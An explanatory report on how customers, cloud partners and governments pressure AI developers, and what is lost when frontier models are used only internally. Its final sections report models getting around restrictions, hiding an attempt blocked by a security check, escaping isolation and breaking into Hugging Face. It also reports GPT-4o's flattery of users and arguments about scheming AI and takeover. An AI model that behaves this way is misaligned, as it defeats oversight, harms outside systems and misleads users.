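# Internal-only use of frontier AI models and the leverage of customers, deployers and cloud partners

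## Who depends on whom when AI models are sold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models. These developers sell access to their models, but customers rarely receive the model itself. It runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. Customers send it requests over the internet and usually pay according to how much text goes in and comes out.

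A business that has built its software around an AI model depends on the developer to keep running it. The developer in turn depends on its customers for revenue and on other companies for data centres. Anyone the developer depends on can threaten to stop doing business with it, and so has some power over how it behaves. But frontier models have also become useful for AI research, and a developer might decide that its best model is worth more for building the next one than as a product, in which case it could stop selling that model or never start.

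### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a convenient example because the company published a long account of how the model went from training to outside users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that developers publish for a new model, describes training in two steps. In pretraining, the model learned from public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Post-training then shaped it into an assistant, with Anthropic's written statement of values for its models as the standard.

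Outsiders are already involved at this stage, though hardly any of them can use the model yet. Workers from data platforms compare the model's answers and try to provoke bad ones. Investors put up money long before any customer repays it. Cloud partners, meaning companies that supply a developer with computing capacity, resell its models, or do both, provide the machines. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

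Anthropic saved snapshots of the model at successive stages of training and tested them. It also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives testers a better idea of what the model can do. Early signs suggested the model was very capable, and the company worried about what it might do on internal systems. So for the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely.

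Anthropic employees began using early versions of the model on 24 February and worked with them for the next six weeks while testing continued. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The company used their results in its risk assessment but kept the decision about release.

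Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic therefore offered it to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's own safety policy did not require it to limit the release.

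Most commercial models go one step further and are sold to anyone who will pay. Anthropic took that step on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos and has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the versions of 9 November are one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos 5.2 for security or biomedical work.

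An API customer is a person or firm that pays to send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud partner's machines. The requests go through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own products or operations, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on Fable. Many firms are both API customers and deployers.

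Customers can buy Anthropic's models directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on its own platform on the day of the launch. The big cloud companies rent Anthropic the computers it uses to train and run its models, and they also sell those models once they are released.

Governments also test models before release and can interrupt access to them afterward. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of US government directives. The company later restored access to Fable 5.

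Internal-only use means that only a model's developer uses it. Outside testers are a slight exception, since they receive the model, but only to examine it and not to do their own work with it. Restricted release means access for outsiders whom the developer or a government has selected. General release means access for anyone who accepts the terms and pays. Mythos Preview went from internal-only use to restricted release in April 2026. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and it is under general release with one set of safeguards and restricted release with the other.

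Internal-only use can be a short period before launch or a permanent arrangement. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes this distinction and gives GPT-4 as an example of the first kind. OpenAI had the model available internally for six months before the public could use it.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers mostly call the in-house stage "internal deployment", but they disagree about what the phrase covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They worried about risks building up out of outsiders' sight, and thought it likely that a growing number of the most capable systems would be used only internally, possibly for their entire service life.

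*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds a starting point for deployment, which begins when a system is no longer just being built by engineers but performs tasks and creates value for the company. Read strictly, the word "exclusively" would rule out any model that a few outside testers had tried. Acharya and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Pistillo quotes, avoid this by allowing for "a few external experts" given access by the company.

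*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" inside the developer, whether or not customers can buy it too. Privileged tasks materially shape the developer's AI research, development work or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the core systems on which everything else runs. It argues that, for most concerns, customer access makes no difference. A model that rewrites training code with little supervision poses the same oversight problem either way. The paper uses the term "unreleased model" for a model that only its developer can use, and accepts that such models raise further difficulties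 because outsiders have a harder time judging what they can do.

On 1 March 2026, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview and no partner had it. Stix and colleagues would count the model as internally deployed, leaving aside the testers. Charnock and colleagues would too if some of the work was privileged, which it probably was. They cite Anthropic's own figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used the model, and the system card mentions its contributions to internal AI research.

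The partners had access on 8 April, so under the exclusive-use definition internal deployment was over, even if nothing inside the company had changed. Under the privileged-task definition, it continued for as long as Anthropic's researchers kept using the model for that kind of work. The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a developer kept a model to itself and used it only to sort job applications, Stix and colleagues would call that internal deployment, but Charnock and colleagues would not.

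Both definitions are relevant to the power of outsiders. The exclusive-use definition, which is close to what "internal-only use" means, concerns whether a model is on sale, and therefore whether anyone can stop buying it. The privileged-task definition concerns what the developer gets out of the model other than through sales. A developer could benefit a great deal from using a model internally and also sell it.

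### Leverage as dependence

Leverage is the ability to change a developer's conduct by threatening to withdraw something it needs. An outsider's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose from the withdrawal compared with how much the outsider would lose. The developer can ignore the threat if its own loss would be small, and it has little reason to believe the threat if the outsider's loss would be very large.

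In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $1 billion a month, including $100 million from one large customer and $10,000 from one small customer. The developer has already committed to paying for its machines, so when a customer leaves, the developer loses the whole payment and saves nothing, at least until it finds another buyer for the capacity. Both customers ask for the same change in the developer's conduct, which would cost the developer $5 million a month.

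Considering only money, a developer should agree to a change a customer asks for when p × L is greater than C. Here L is the developer's monthly loss if the customer leaves, p is the developer's estimate of the chance that refusing would make the customer leave, and C is the cost of the change.

Suppose the large customer could move to a rival's model at a one-off cost of $40 million for rewriting and retesting its software. The move would be painful but feasible, and the developer puts the chance of it at one in ten. Refusing would cost the developer an expected $10 million a month, twice the cost of agreeing, so it agrees. The small customer could switch in an afternoon. It depends on the developer far less than the large customer does, and the developer may be certain that it will leave. Even so, refusing costs only $10,000 a month, so the developer refuses. Ten thousand firms of that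 size would matter as much to the developer as the large customer, but only if they left together.

A large customer can have little leverage if it has no alternative. If the large customer's product instead worked with no other model, leaving would cost it $150 million a month in lost sales. The developer would lose as much as before if the customer left, but it would put the chance of that at one in a hundred. Its expected loss would fall to $1 million, and it would refuse the customer's demand.

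Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by use. Many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so their main expense in leaving is rebuilding whatever they have built on the model. Anthropic's accounts also show commitments to buy at least $475 billion in future services from cloud companies, much of which it owes however little its customers use. If a large customer left, Anthropic would lose that revenue but still owe most of the bill.

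The same comparison applies to other outsiders, with some adjustment. A cloud partner that withdrew would take away machines that the developer needs for both training and sales, and would lose a very large customer. Investors have already handed over their money, so they can withhold only the next payment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total that Anthropic has raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion of it on hand.

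Votes are a separate source of power for shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its public offering, provided that a company set up by the founders would receive a special share just before the offering was completed. That share would carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Another class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carries almost no voting rights. Governments can also use leverage, for instance as buyers. An order to take a model off the market works differently, because the developer obeys to avoid legal punishment, whether or not it needs anything from the government.

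Suppose a developer keeps its best model for internal-only use and sells its second-best. Outsiders might lose power over the company, because it might need their money or machines less than before. They might also lose power over the best model itself, including what the developer uses it for, which safeguards it applies and which outsiders can examine it. One loss could happen without the other. The large customer in the example might still be able to cost the developer $100 million a month, but that threat might not change how the developer runs a model the customer has never bought.

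## How buyers put pressure on developers

Buyers can put pressure on a developer by spending less, moving to a rival, complaining in public, or bargaining over the contract. Most disputes involve more than one of these. For instance, a customer who moves to a rival also stops paying, and complaints worry a developer more when customers also cancel.

### Withholding revenue

An API customer that pays by use can cut its spending by sending fewer requests. The share of the developer's revenue that a single customer can withdraw depends on how many others are paying.

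According to Sacra, which compiles financial data for investors and draws these figures from Anthropic's own accounts, no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest together provided about 25%. Over the twelve months to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each. They provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

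On those figures, the average large customer spent about $2.2 million in the year and the average small one about $230. An average top-five customer, with about 5% of revenue, could do real damage by leaving, but Anthropic's fast growth would limit it. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45%, or about $5 billion, from the quarter before. Five percent of third-quarter revenue is $840 million, which growth at the same pace would replace within weeks.

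A shortage of computing capacity further weakens a customer's threat to leave. An analyst interviewed in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a Morningstar article for investors, thinks capacity could limit how much Anthropic can sell. If other customers are waiting, the developer can give them the capacity that a departing customer stops using.

Buyers also cut spending without explaining why. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described companies' alarm at their AI bills. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to realize how much they spent on Claude.

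Anthropic's growth did slow after that. The first-half total implies that revenue rose by roughly 150% between the first and second quarters, compared with 45% in the third. But Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mostly to other causes. He cites people's dislike of several Anthropic models, the impressive quality of OpenAI's Astra, and Fable's problems over data retention, along with a possible seasonal dip. A developer would have to guess from these numbers which complaint to address. Most customers were not withholding business, either. Sacra puts net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

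### Switching to a rival

A customer can more credibly threaten to switch to another developer than to go without a model, because it would still have a working product. The developer would also lose the revenue to a competitor. The threat depends on whether a good enough substitute exists and how difficult or expensive it would be to move.

In August 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* described Anthropic as badly exposed to this threat, because it depended heavily on two customers and OpenAI had just released GPT-5 at a lower price. The article also cited evidence that businesses put performance before price and upgrade to the newest models within weeks. But upgrading is often easier than switching developers, because a customer can take a newer model from the same developer without rebuilding much. By 2026, no customer accounted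 for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company was far less exposed to any one buyer's decision.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, so a buyer unhappy with one developer can usually expect a rival to catch up fairly soon. It also estimates that Anthropic has 54% of the market for AI coding tools in businesses. Those businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their software testing, release systems and compliance procedures. Replacing the model does not undo that integration, so switching may get harder the longer a customer stays, even though rival models may improve in that time.

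Some deployers make switching easy by offering several developers' models in one product. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, published by the Brookings Institution, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) give the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose users can choose among many models. An unhappy user can change developers without changing tools. They worry this might not last, because SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, has signalled that it will probably buy Cursor and would then have a reason to favour Grok.

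Customers also react when a developer withdraws its best models. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. Its revenue growth slowed that month and then recovered, according to two investors cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*. Investors are not neutral observers, and one month is a short test, but their account suggests that keeping a top model off the market costs a developer revenue.

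### Public complaint

Individual subscribers had the quickest success of any buyers. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired several older models from ChatGPT, its consumer product. These included GPT-4o, previously the default for most users. Willison (2025) found in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that losing it was the biggest single complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Many people missed the model's personality and conversational style.

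OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took public questions about the launch on Reddit, and users filled the session with complaints. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some users were also cancelling their subscriptions. On 8 August, Altman announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025) quotes him admitting that OpenAI had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

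The following week OpenAI made GPT-4o available by default to everyone on a paid plan and brought back three other models, which users could turn on in settings. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

A Plus subscription cost $20 a month, so no single subscriber had any leverage, and it would have taken 50,000 cancellations to cost OpenAI $1 million a month. But the complaints were public, so users could see how many others were angry, and OpenAI could see that it faced thousands of possible cancellations at once. Meeting the demand would also cost OpenAI little, since it already had the model and only needed to put it back on the menu and keep some machines running it. C in the earlier formula was therefore small, so even a modest expected loss was enough.

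The concession did not extend to people on the free plan, who stayed on GPT-5, according to BTW Media's *GPT-4o returns after GPT-5 backlash but with conditions*. Roth's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models. If most users moved on, the remaining fans would have little leverage over OpenAI. The protest also depended on people having talked to GPT-4o every day and knowing exactly what they had lost. They could not have organised around a model that OpenAI had never released.

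### Contract terms

Before signing, large buyers can ask for conditions such as permission for particular uses, limits on how long the developer keeps their data, notice before it retires a model, or a right to run their own tests. If the developer refuses, it may lose the sale. Small customers rarely negotiate and mostly accept the developer's standard terms or go elsewhere.

The US defence department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, had won unusually good terms from Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these terms among the undisputed facts. The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts,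 and it could not change or shut down a model once the department was running it. The department and outside cloud companies did their own testing of each new model before it went into use.

That last condition gave a customer some power to inspect and reject a model, but only one that the department was about to use.

Private complaints could also be effective. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and gave up little by doing so.

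### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025, the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

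In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that all of its AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar the company from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Hegseth also mentioned that the department had plenty of other vendors. OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

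Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March, along with an order to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days.

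If the department had stopped buying and done nothing else, Anthropic would have lost fairly little revenue. Their main agreement, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $50 million per half-year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The department also used Claude through contractors, so the true share was larger, but still too small to threaten the company.

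Hegseth's ban on contractors was a much bigger threat, because it used other companies' dependence on the department against Anthropic. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic feared that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and remove between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients.

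Anthropic refused anyway. In the formula, p was close to 1 and L was billions of dollars, so a developer thinking only about money would probably have given in. Anthropic maintained that dropping the two restrictions would undermine its founding purpose, a harm that is not easily included in C.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions before her on 26 March. In Washington, a federal appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, explained that after both rulings Anthropic could not have defence contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their work for the Pentagon.

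On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but found that its punishment of Anthropic was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism and an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". The department's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can read. After the ruling, a senior official insisted that the designation still applied to the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

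On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation before it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would do what it needed. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

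The two courts therefore disagree about how far a government buyer can go when a supplier rejects its terms. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that distrusts a model can simply not buy it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government replied that it had to act quickly and might face new red lines later. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, since it has reversed similar rulings before.

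The government was never quite willing to do without Anthropic. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the defence department could not buy from the other developers that would accept its terms. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying the model after the announcement.

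### Developers' power over their customers

A developer can also threaten to withdraw. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a start-up that sold an AI coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Ramzanali and Wheeler recount that one of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company about to join a rival.

Anthropic did not cite any rule that Windsurf had broken, and OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf. Anthropic gave up one customer's payments, while Windsurf lost a model that its own customers wanted. Windsurf could offer other models, but not Claude on the same terms as its competitors, which included Anthropic's own Claude Code.

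Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that many start-ups are in a similar position. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had built their business around AI from the beginning. Nearly all of them depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, estimates that businesses paid more than $37 billion for access to such models in 2025, three times as much as the year before.

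Having three suppliers is better than having one, but all three also sell their own applications. A start-up that leaves one for fear of competition will probably end up buying from another competitor. Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws to stop developers from discriminating against customers in this way.

Large companies can lose access too. In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its ban on using the service to build a competing product. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to ChatGPT, points out that a developer can also put pressure on customers less visibly, through prices, usage limits or delayed access to new versions. Delayed access matters most for a start-up that competes with its supplier. If the developer uses a new model in its own products for a few months before selling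 it, the start-up has to compete using the old one.

### Do customers act in the public interest?

Customers can be seen as a check on developers because they suffer when a model fails. A bank whose assistant leaks account details will lose clients and may face lawsuits, so it has good reason to demand a secure and predictable model. It can afford to test the model properly and can switch to another developer if the results are bad. If enough customers do this, the developer will make its models safer for everyone, including people who didn't ask. This pressure doesn't require a new law and can work quickly. OpenAI changed course on GPT-4o in about a day, whereas the courts had still not settled Anthropic's dispute after eight months.

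The objection is that customers pay for what benefits them. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the attack harms the hospital and its patients, and the developer's other customers may never hear about it. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality. A customer may even be better off with weaker safeguards, because safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. On this view, buyers will mostly push for more capable models, lower prices and fewer restrictions, and a developer that responds to them could become more dangerous.

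The cases fit the objection better, because no buyer in them insisted on tighter limits on what a model could be used for. Enterprise customers mostly complained about quality and cost, and ChatGPT users wanted a familiar personality back. The defence department, which applied by far the most pressure, wanted to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and two of Anthropic's rivals had agreed to its terms.

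That is weaker evidence than it may seem. Companies negotiate in private, so a bank's refusal to buy an insecure model does not make the news. Fewer restrictions are not always worse for the public either, since the disease-control agency needed Claude to answer questions that the commercial version refused. The defence department could also reply that an elected government has a better claim to represent the public than a company's founders do. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court majority took a similar view and treated balancing the risks of new technology as part of Hegseth's job.

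The department's tests of each new Claude model are probably the best example of a customer's interests matching the public's. The department tests to protect itself, but other users benefit if Anthropic then fixes the problems for everyone. But the department is concerned with the model it is about to run, and has much less reason to ask how Anthropic uses a model that stays inside the company, even if it has the leverage to get an answer.

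## What outsiders learn from a released model

Customers have to know that something is wrong before they can put pressure on a developer. The defence department learns about a model by testing it, and most of what the public knows also starts with someone using the model. Kwon and Casper list five sources of information about a model on the market: the launch itself, user reports, analysis by researchers, news coverage, and scrutiny by competitors. They argue that a model used only by its developer produces none of these, so outsiders know only what the developer chooses to disclose.

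Users are usually the first to find a fault in a released model. Researchers and journalists then investigate it, and after that the wider public and lawmakers hear about it. The developer can respond at any point. In one well-documented case from 2025, the developer responded within days, while public officials took months.

### GPT-4o and flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

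OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing done before the update's launch, which included automated tests, safety checks, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

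The sycophancy probably came from a set of changes to one stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

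The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat bad model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the measurements looked fine.

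Officials got involved later, largely through the press. In June, the New York Times published an investigation into people whose conversations with chatbots had fed their delusions. That investigation prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. In September, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified at a US Senate hearing (Fortune, 2025). In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, by the count in ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

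The letter from the Attorneys General (2025) cites press reports and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o fault, and takes part of its definition of sycophancy almost word for word from that account. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026. One would let independent testers examine models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Virginia legislators sent two chatbot bills to the state's technology commission, JCOTS, for study. Its report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), includes mandatory transparency among its options.

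The April update explains only part of this, because the attorneys general were reacting to many incidents and to several companies' products. But nearly all their evidence came from people using released models, and they could hardly have written the letter without it.

OpenAI's experts had also noticed something before the launch, but users' reports were more numerous and public, which made the fault much harder to dismiss. Users are not reliable judges either, since their clicks had helped to cause the problem and the people in the trial had liked the result.

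### The case against secrecy

If a developer keeps a model to itself, a fault like this one might never affect anyone who would complain. Stix and colleagues expected developers to test internal models less thoroughly than products and to discover many of their faults only after something had gone wrong. A developer that sells a model has a commercial reason to fix its faults, because it wants customers to trust the model. That reason is weaker when only employees use the model.

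They also worried that outsiders would lose track of progress. For about a decade, anyone could follow AI capabilities from one public release to the next and roughly guess what would come later. If a developer used its models to speed up its own research and released none of them, governments could face capabilities they had no time to prepare for. The developer might also gain enormous economic and political power without anyone outside noticing. Or it might rely on a model that covertly pursued goals its makers did not intend (known as scheming) and let it help build its successors.

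AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) makes a similar argument with an example from that summer. OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but did not plan to release it for months. The article is mostly about security. Spies would rather steal an internal model than wait for the released one, and someone who tampered with it could corrupt the models it helped to train. Policymakers cannot judge these dangers without knowing what the models can do, so the article calls on the US government to require more information from developers about their most capable internal systems.

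In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo makes the most detailed case against secret development. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought a company could well train one before 2030. He expected its leaders to want to keep the system secret because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up, and someone shutting the project down. Meanwhile, they would use it to build even more powerful systems.

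In that situation, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system had the goals they intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects such a group to make mistakes, some of them very hard to correct, because a system with the wrong goals might try to keep anyone from noticing. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believe to be safe. Even if they were right, they would have more power than any small group has ever had, and could use the system to take over the government.

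Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race between developers and that whoever cut the most corners would win. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

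That premise is important because, if news of a breakthrough would make rivals go much faster, publishing it could leave everyone with less time for safety work. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident about his conclusions, and he accepts that openness would help some bad actors learn things sooner.

As a remedy, he wants developers to report their best internal test results and publish a safety case, a document arguing that their work does not endanger the public. Employees should be free to criticise it openly. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model that a developer is still using internally. He does not propose publishing the model itself, which he thinks would put it in the hands of terrorists. A developer could do all of this without selling anything. Much of the information argument for release is really an argument for letting many independent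 people use the model, and commercial release is just the usual way of doing that.

### Two cases from OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI had a chance to find faults without outside users when a limited number of staff used one of its general-purpose models under monitoring. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. When the model reached a restriction, it often kept trying until it found a way around it, whereas older models usually gave up.

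In one case, staff had told the model to post some results only on the company's internal chat. It got past its restrictions and also posted them on a public website, to follow the instructions for the benchmark it was working on. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for a problem, and disguised what it was doing after a security check blocked its first attempt.

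OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can seem harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

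This is good evidence that internal use can reveal some of the faults that a release would. Employees found faults that tests had missed, and OpenAI fixed them before any customer was at risk. But the public learned about them from a document in which OpenAI chose the examples and did not say how many failures there had been. Outsiders had seen only one of the failures themselves, when several people working on the same benchmark found results that the model had posted and used them in their own entries.

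OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. That may have been true of the model in question. But on the same day, OpenAI's investigators discovered that other agents (AI models that take actions on a computer by themselves) running inside the company had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

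The break-in happened during internal tests of how well several models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since gone on sale, played a smaller part. OpenAI had given the models weaker safeguards than its products have and relied on isolation to contain them. The models escaped that isolation, communicated with one another without permission, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

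Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible but did not know whose model they were running. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack material. It had to use an open-weight model instead, which anyone with the hardware can run because its developer has published the parameters.

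Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to trace the intrusion to its own agents. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July, about a week after the worst of the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant.

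Hugging Face had no access to the model that did most of the damage, so it could not have tested the model beforehand or threatened to stop paying for it. Hugging Face also disclosed the incident publicly before OpenAI knew it was responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, OpenAI would have had far more control over what outsiders learned.

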